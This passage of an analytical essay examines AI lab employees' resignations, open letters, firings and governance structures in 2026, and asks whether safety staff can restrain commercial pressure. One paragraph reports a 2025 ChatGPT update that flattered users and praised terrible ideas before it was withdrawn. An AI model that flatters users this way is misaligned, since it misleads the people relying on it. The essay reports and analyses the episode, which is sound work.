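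"Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026 that followed the Hugging Face attack, had far more signatures but was hardly dissent. More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Senior executives signed too, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

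Signing a letter is safe when the boss has signed it too. The letter is therefore poor evidence that lab employees would oppose their employer over the speed of AI development, though it is good evidence that many of them worry about it. At OpenAI, 394 people signed. OpenAI fired one of their colleagues, Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", about two months later. She and the company disagree about why.

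### The departures of 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and published a letter warning that the "world is in peril". Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) quoted his statement that the team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not publicly identify a decision he thought was wrong. According to HeraldNet, he planned to return to England and take a degree in poetry. The value of the unvested shares he gave up is not public, but his plan to study poetry suggests that he did not leave for more money.

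Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, quit the same week and explained why in a guest essay for the *New York Times*. She no longer believed the company wanted to support her work on preventing AI from manipulating its users or benefiting only those who could afford it. Neither resignation seems to have changed what the companies did.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition makes every frontier lab invest too little in safety. He did not single out Anthropic, but he thought it had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly by luck. He wrote that the public would not support slowing AI development while no one outside the companies could see the frontier.

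Benton did not discuss money, but the move probably cost him a lot because METR has no shares to grant. It also let him leave without giving up his voice. In Hirschman's account, someone who exits usually can no longer influence the organisation from inside, but METR had just examined OpenAI's internal records of the Hugging Face attack, which gave its staff a view of a lab that few outsiders get, though such access still depends on the labs' permission.

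Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew far more attention than any of these. He worked on making models more capable, though many people took him for a safety researcher. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data.

In the posts announcing his departure, Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not take. He also urged other lab researchers to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down.

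He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. But he feared that it would have to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He rejected the argument that someone careful should build dangerous systems first, which allows safety-minded people to build them in good conscience, but he did not accuse the lab of abandoning its stated mission.

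Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain by raising the company's valuation. This partly answers critics who think the labs talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. He still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he held shares, but he criticised that company at least as harshly. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would presumably have reduced the value of those shares.

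His posts reached more than 100 million people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with roughly one million views for Sharma's letter in its first two days and 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and British politicians were proposing new restrictions. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mostly to timing, because by September large majorities of Americans opposed data centres near their homes and were ready to hear bad news about AI.

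In the rule for when speaking out is worthwhile, $p$ is the chance that it changes the outcome. Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart with broadly similar warnings, and one had about a hundred times the audience of the other. Attention isn't the same as influence, but if even attention is this unpredictable, nobody can estimate $p$ with much confidence. People who speak out may mostly be those with a large $C$, who would want to have spoken even if nothing came of it.

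David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public at the start of October. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* he wrote that the company's "culture is broken". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarises his main argument that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which guarantees periodic failures. He thought these failures would grow as the systems became more capable, and he wanted something closer to the care that people take in running a nuclear plant. OpenAI replied that it kept strengthening its safety and security practices.

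Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. If his first grant of shares vested over the usual four, he already owned seven-eighths of it, and the company had promised in 2024 not to cancel vested equity. He therefore probably risked less money by speaking than Kokotajlo or Coxon had. This makes his motive harder for outsiders to establish, though it doesn't make him less sincere.

### Agreement from people who stayed

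Coxon's resignation was also unusual because colleagues who had not resigned publicly agreed with some of Coxon's claims. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct about what AI developers believe. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quoted his personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one.

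Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports him as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He said he was not speaking for Anthropic.

Both men had a job to lose, and presumably shares as well. Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public within weeks, a time when companies normally want senior staff to say as little as possible. Still, they had agreed with Coxon about the danger, but not with his charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Anthropic was itself about to warn investors of existential risks, so their statements were close to company policy, though a similar statement from a senior engineer at an aircraft manufacturer would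 be shocking.

Hubinger went further when he wrote, under his own name, that Anthropic had no adequate plan. An investor or a regulator could use that remark against the company. Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, vouched for his sincerity, noting that Hubinger had started nearly ten years earlier, when nobody was getting rich from language models. Benton is a friend and therefore not neutral, but anyone can check when Hubinger started.

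Benton also wrote his essay partly in response to Coxon's resignation. He had meant to explain his own departure at some point, and the resignation made him want to do it sooner. One person's exit can therefore lead others to voice opinions they already held, much as a letter does, because it makes it easier to speak next.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the beginning of October 2026. The company told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they mishandled sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company.

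Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported her mistake within minutes.

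OpenAI told NPR that each of the three fired researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company has not published its evidence. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations and denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

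The letter is a good source on what the three researchers valued, whatever the truth about the firings. They called OpenAI "much more than a job" and said its mission was central to their lives. They were proud of the company and urged their former colleagues to hold it to its mission. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," a sentence that hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 to support Altman, and used it to remind the company of what it owed its staff.

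They also insisted that close contact with outside experts was part of their work. An army can ask its members to seek approval from their superiors and keep its affairs internal. But a safety researcher who investigates an incident with METR has to build trust with people the lab doesn't employ, and the better he does this, the more his managers may question his loyalty.

### Disagreements that leave no record

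People who disagree with a lab usually do so less visibly, and those who leave individually seldom write an open letter about it. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that only about 16 remained. He did not think they had coordinated their exits, and described them as "sort of individually giving up". The count is one critic's estimate.

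Internal objections are even harder to see, especially successful ones. Ryan Beiermeister's concerns about an OpenAI product reached the press after she lost her job in January 2026. If her managers had agreed and changed the product, outsiders would probably never have heard about the argument. The public record therefore overrepresents failed objections, which makes objecting privately look more futile than it may be.

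The missing cases also make it impossible to calculate who is more likely to speak out. Suppose a lab has 200 safety staff, of whom 160 are mission-driven and 40 pay-driven, and 5 percent of each group goes public in a given year. Observers would see eight mission-driven critics and two pay-driven ones. They might conclude that conviction makes people speak out, although both groups are equally likely to do so in this example. They might also mistake the two pay-driven critics for mission-driven ones, since someone who leaves after a quarrel over promotion has good reason to describe it as a matter of conscience.

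Resignation letters are weak evidence of motive for the same reason. Better evidence includes what people gave up, such as Coxon's shares, and what they did before they had an audience. As a doctoral student, Korbak studied how to align language models. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, and Wang led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. Their careers suggest a commitment to the field that began before their dispute with OpenAI.

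### The cases on the grid

The table places each case on the grid of motive and loyalty. The placements are inferred from public information, mostly after the event, so they can show where the grid fits badly but can't confirm that the grid is right.

| Case | Safety staff? | Status when they spoke | Money at risk | Likely place on the grid | Does the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter, 2023 | Some | Employed | A share sale, if Altman did not return | All four cells | Can't tell; motive and loyalty agreed |
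| Right to Warn, 2024 | Yes, those named | Eight former, five serving | Jobs and shares for those still at OpenAI; much less for the others | Mission-driven, loyal to the field | Yes, though the serving OpenAI staff hid their names |
| Court brief, 2025 | Most | Former | Probably little | Mission-driven, loyal to the field | Yes, but with some of the same people |
| Letter on the Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Not specifically | Employed | Jobs and unvested shares | Loyal to the field; motives unknown | Yes; people spoke alongside many peers |
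| Sharma | Yes | Resigned | Unknown | Mission-driven; loyalty unclear | Partly; he explained his exit but left the field |
| Benton | Yes | Resigned | Probably unvested shares | Mission-driven, loyal to the field | Yes |
| Coxon | No | Resigned | All his Anthropic shares; he kept his OpenAI shares | Mission-driven, judging by his exit | No; his earlier career gave little sign of it |
| Hubinger and Marks | Yes | Employed | Jobs and probably shares | Mission-driven, loyal to lab and field | No; they spoke publicly, and Hubinger still defended the lab |
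| Robinson | Yes | Resigned | Probably little | Mission-driven; loyalty may have changed | Partly; he became a harsh critic after long service |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Yes | Fired | Jobs and probably unvested shares | Mission-driven, loyal to lab and field | Partly; they went public only after the lab dismissed them |

Benton is the closest match to the invented researcher who came from a nonprofit. He moved to a job where he thought he could reduce more risk, probably for less money, and he explained why. The two letters, written mostly by former employees, also fit the prediction that mission-driven people with loyalties outside the lab are the most likely to go public. There is no clear case of a pay-driven employee who attacked a lab alone, as the grid predicts, but such a person would be unlikely to admit it.

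Coxon's dissent was the hardest to predict. Before September 2026, an observer would have seen a researcher who made models more capable and had moved from one rich lab to another, much like a specialist who changes employers for better pay. He may always have been mission-driven without outsiders knowing, or the incidents of that summer may have changed his mind, in which case a survey in the spring would have put him in the wrong category. The definition of safety staff also matters, because people who build models can see the danger as clearly as those who test them. A study limited to safety teams would have missed Coxon's resignation, the most widely read in the industry's history.

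Hubinger's post contradicts the more specific prediction that staff who are loyal to their lab, like the invented tester, rarely dissent in public while they trust its leaders. He wrote that he trusted Anthropic to try its best, but also that it had no adequate plan. His criticism was partly of the state of the science, which makes him a weaker counterexample, but it was also of his employer.

The four main resignations of 2026 were publicly about broader concerns than any one launch. Sharma wrote about values under pressure, Benton and Coxon about a race between companies, and Robinson about a way of working. Only Beiermeister is known to have objected to a specific product, and she did so internally. These cases therefore barely test the grid's predictions about a launch that someone thinks is unsafe. Safety staff may often object to launches in private and resign only when they have lost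 faith in the whole enterprise.

The grid's biggest fault is that it classifies people as loyal to either the lab or the field. The three fired researchers were devoted to both OpenAI and the outside organisations they worked with, and Hubinger seems similarly attached to both Anthropic and the field. Moskos made the same mistake by treating institution and occupation as opposite ends of one scale, when the Air Force surveys found them to be largely separate. Loyalty to the lab and loyalty to the field probably need separate scales too.

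If loyalty to the company and loyalty to the field are measured separately, someone high on both would warn the public about the technology while defending the company, as Hubinger did. Someone high only on loyalty to the field would criticise the company and leave. This revision is based on the known cases, so only new ones can test it. Researchers could ask current safety staff how much they trust their lab's leaders and respected outsiders, rating each separately, then seal the answers and compare them with what the same people do over the next few years.

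## Do mission-driven staff hold back commercial pressure?

On one view, safety staff hold back commercial pressure, and they don't have to resign or sign a letter to do it. They can ask for more testing, more computing power or a later launch, and a lab that would struggle to replace them has a reason to listen. It also has a reason to keep them convinced of its mission, since committed people may work less or leave once they stop believing in it.

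Critics in the AI safety community have long suspected that safety staff mainly provide reassurance. In their view, customers, recruits and regulators see serious people working on the risks and conclude that the lab has those risks under control, while competition still determines how fast it develops AI.

The same safety team can hold back commercial pressure and also serve the lab's commercial interests. A tester who delays a launch by a week, for example, also makes the product look better tested. These roles conflict only when safety staff want something that would delay the lab or cost it money, so those are the decisions to examine.

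### The Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who had helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. They gave themselves four years to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than the people supervising them. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human and let it do much of the remaining work. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

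The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fixed amount, 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, that amount would have been 10 percent of the total after one year and 5 percent after two. People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said the team didn't know whether it would get the 20 percent every year or spread over four years. They said the team never received anything close to its share, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

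The team lost its most powerful defender in November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and then lost his own seat on the board, although he had changed his mind within days. In May 2024 he and Leike both announced that they were leaving. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

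OpenAI broke up the team that week and moved its remaining members to other research groups. John Schulman, another cofounder, took over the company's alignment work. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar research, and Schulman followed in August.

This is strong evidence against the idea that safety staff can effectively hold back commercial pressure. Leike had skills that every lab wanted, a public promise of a share of OpenAI's computing power and, for the first few months, an ally on the board, yet he could not get that share. The promise also helped OpenAI recruit, since the announcement invited researchers to join. Chips were scarce for OpenAI's product teams too, but a guaranteed share is only useful when there isn't enough for everyone. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who had left or would not give their names.

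Leike's resignation may have achieved more than his requests did. Within two weeks, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Altman was a member until that September, when the company said the committee would be independent and could delay launches. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how a 2025 agreement with California's attorney general confirmed this power. The committee can now halt the release of a model even if it meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. However, the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements broke in the same week as Leike's criticism, and the attorney general had influence because OpenAI wanted to restructure, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to Leike.

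### The Mission Alignment team

In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher who had been there for years. Its roughly six members explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026, moved its members to other teams and made Achiam the company's "chief futurist". The company described this as a routine reorganisation.

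The team had no authority over launches and no promised share of computing power, so closing it removed little restraint. The closure is harder to reconcile with the view that safety staff provide reassurance. A lab that keeps such teams mainly for show should hesitate to close them, because each closure brings bad press, yet OpenAI closed two in less than two years. It may have thought it had enough other safety staff to reassure people, or that few customers were paying attention.

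### Objections to particular releases

The clearest case of people delaying a release over safety concerns came at Anthropic. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back to test it further and avoid starting a race. The cofounders made that decision, so employees didn't have to persuade their bosses. The delay showed that committed people could give up a commercial lead, but OpenAI took that lead when it released ChatGPT in November, and the race began anyway.

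Employees with less power have had less success. The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had already chosen a May launch date for a model called GPT-4o, and that safety staff had about a week for their main tests. Some employees complained that the company had invited them to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI released it on schedule. The company conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners.

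A year later, OpenAI published an account of overruling its own testers. In April 2025 it prepared an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Some of the expert testers who try each model before release thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because the automated tests looked good and users who tried it liked it. Three days later, after users complained that ChatGPT was praising terrible ideas, OpenAI began withdrawing the update. It admitted that it had made the wrong call and promised to block future launches over this kind of concern, even when the test results looked good.

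The testers were right, but it took public embarrassment to reverse the decision. Still, their objection was on record when the update failed, which probably made it easier to change the rules afterwards. Safety staff may often have more influence on the next launch than on the current one.

Staff have forced at least one large reversal, at Google in 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, then told staff that the company would not renew the contract. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. The protesters were mostly ordinary engineers, and they far outnumbered any safety team.

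Failed objections are more likely to appear in the public record than successful ones, so these few cases are not a fair sample. Even so, neither Leike's team nor OpenAI's testers could get the company to make a sacrifice it did not already want to make.

### Who can stop a launch

Safety staff advise executives, who usually make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision. Its chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the commercial company's board, but many directors of the foundation that controls OpenAI do. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for people who sit on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

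When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it explained that a team of its employees studies whether each new model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and that the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Rohan Sharma (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board.

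The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of its seven directors. They can therefore change who supervises the chief executive, but they can't cancel a launch. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the filing explicitly gives them no authority over daily management or strategy.

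Rohan Sharma, who advises standards bodies on AI, proposed a financial test of safety commitments. Before approving a launch, a company should work out how a 90-day delay would affect its cash, its obligations to customers and its staff's pay. Otherwise, it may be unable to afford a pause that it has the right to make.

A rough version of this test suggests that Anthropic could afford one delay. Mowshowitz put its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter, and its cash at $131 billion. If a delay had kept revenue at the previous quarter's level of about $11.6 billion, Anthropic would have taken in about $5.2 billion less, an amount equal to 4 percent of its cash. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. It can pay for that only if it keeps growing, so regularly falling behind its rivals could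 ruin it.

In the filing, Anthropic also gives investors a cautious account of how much it would sacrifice for safety. The cover states the company's public-benefit purpose, but Mowshowitz thought that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce it. He also concluded that Anthropic would pace its development only if the whole industry did. Many of its employees had signed the July letter in favour of pacing, and under this position the company can agree with them without giving anything up.

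### What the employee shares can do

Anthropic issues Class E shares to staff other than the cofounders. These shares carry votes only on limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections, so they probably give staff no say in ordinary decisions. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) explains that in general shareholder votes, a single share held by the cofounders has 50.1 percent of the votes and the Class A shares sold to the public have the other 49.9 percent, leaving none for Class E. These votes also elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

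Anthropic's employees have power because they and the cofounders can together overrule the trust. If the cofounders needed employees' votes to do this, staff could either protect the trust by refusing or help the cofounders defeat it. When OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive, more than nine in ten employees sided with him against the directors whose job was to protect the mission. Anthropic's staff might also side with cofounders they trust, especially if the trustees' decision threatened the value of the staff's ordinary shares.

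Safety staff could not decide such a vote alone. AlgeriaTech's estimate for frontier labs would put them at 4 percent of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, or about 210 people. They also could not easily go to court to defend the trust. Rohan Sharma found that a group of outside shareholders must hold 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for at least a year to enforce the trust agreement. At the price of the November share sale, that stake would probably cost around $100 billion.

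A power to overrule the trustees is not necessarily bad for the mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, studied the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission after Unilever bought it. They concluded that this board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its mission. In their view, the danger of such failures can explain why Anthropic gave a large majority of investors a "kill switch" to remove its trustees. They wrote in May, before the filing set out the new share classes, but employees with a vote will also have to judge whether the trustees are protecting the mission or misunderstanding it.

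None of this gives staff a vote on whether to release a model, so the people who test a dangerous system still have to persuade an executive.

### "If we stop, others will take our place"

Many of the safety researchers Benton knows want to do what is right for the world but feel that their companies are trapped, because stopping would let "less conscientious people take their place" and continuing could mean taking part in enormous harm. Benton argued that this does not justify fatalism, since people are choosing to build the technology and could choose differently.

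After he left Anthropic, Jacob Coxon described the resulting mood to *Time* as an "atmosphere of almost resignation". He said people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as they can, even though some see a decent chance of the whole thing spiralling out of control. Staff who think this way may do excellent research, but they are unlikely to hold back commercial pressure much, because they have already stopped contesting the most important decisions.

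The argument about replacement can apply to a whole lab or to one employee. For a lab, it is supported by what happened in 2022, when holding Claude back did not prevent the race. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had abandoned a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The company thought that stopping alone would do little good while competitors carried on. Under its current policy, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on adding little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is a real check, but any lab could make the same argument, and if they all did, none of them would stop.

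The argument for staying depends on who would replace the employee. A lab that attracts many committed applicants can replace a departing safety researcher with someone who cares about safety roughly as much. The fear of leaving the job to someone careless is therefore least justified at a lab like Anthropic, where it seems to be common, and most justified at a lab that few people worried about safety want to join.

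When a hard-to-replace researcher resigns, the effect on the lab also depends on her job. If she makes models more capable, the lab may slow down. If she works on safety, it may continue at the same speed with less knowledge of the risks, unless a law or the lab's own rules prevent it from launching without her work.

### Bengio's case for leaving

In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter asking lab employees to leave. He began the letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), with his own mistake. For years, until ChatGPT changed his mind, he had told himself that catastrophic risks were remote and that other people would find solutions, because he needed to believe this to keep doing work he loved.

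He thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes gives way to making the next model easier to ship. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had just given speeches to the UN Security Council that were very similar to his, but he thought their actions did not match their words. He rejected the argument that America must develop the technology before China, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He believes no country or company is ready to build such systems safely. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time.

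Bengio wanted researchers to work on safer kinds of AI outside the companies. One option was LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. He was therefore recruiting for his own organisation as well as giving moral advice, though he said so openly.

For Bengio's appeal to hold, people who leave the labs must be able to do useful work elsewhere. LawZero's new funding is less than one six-hundredth of Anthropic's cash, though Bengio said there was a plan to secure billions more. These people must also be able to reduce risk more from outside the labs than from inside. Transformer, the newsletter that published his letter, had reported a possible counterexample in September, when OpenAI scrapped a model called Astra 6.1. If safety staff brought that about, they exercised the kind of influence that Bengio considers too weak.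 Transformer approved of the decision but argued that OpenAI should not be the one to make it.

A mass departure is a bigger gamble than a single one. If hundreds of safety researchers left together, the labs could not replace them all with equally careful people, and the public might demand action. But Bengio doesn't expect governments to act in time. If he is right and the labs carry on, the departures would leave the most powerful models with the people who worry about them least. The plan would then depend on LawZero and similar groups building a safe alternative quickly enough to matter.

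### The case for staying

Bengio accepted that safety researchers have real reasons to stay at a lab, especially access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. They can study models before anyone outside sees them. They can also influence their colleagues, keep a record of ignored warnings, and report a danger that an outsider would never learn about. If an accident suddenly makes a lab's leaders more cautious, people who know how to respond will already be there.

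Outside oversight also depends on insiders such as Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI. If everyone like him left, evaluators would have more recruits but fewer people inside the labs willing to help them.

The value of a safety researcher staying at a lab depends heavily on who would replace her, as an invented example shows. Hana works at a lab but could move to a nonprofit job that nobody else would do. The gain from staying is what she achieves at the lab, minus what her replacement would achieve, minus any harm she does by making the lab look safer than it is. The numbers are points of risk reduction on an arbitrary scale.

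| Hana's situation | Her work at the lab | Replacement's work | Harm from reassurance | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The replacement would be nearly as good | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The replacement would care much less | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| The same, but Hana's reputation makes regulators relax | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Hana should stay only in the second case. In all three she does more good work at the lab than she would at the nonprofit, so being more productive there is not enough reason to stay. She may also misjudge the numbers, because her shares, her friends and her interest in the work all make it easier to believe that her replacement would be careless and that nobody is relying on her reputation.

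The case for staying also assumes that Hana would use her position to influence important decisions. She could check whether she has become like Hirschman's official dissenters by writing down each decision she tries to change and the result. If after two years the lab has accepted only the requests that didn't require it to give anything up, she has good evidence that she isn't slowing it down, though her research might still be worth staying for.
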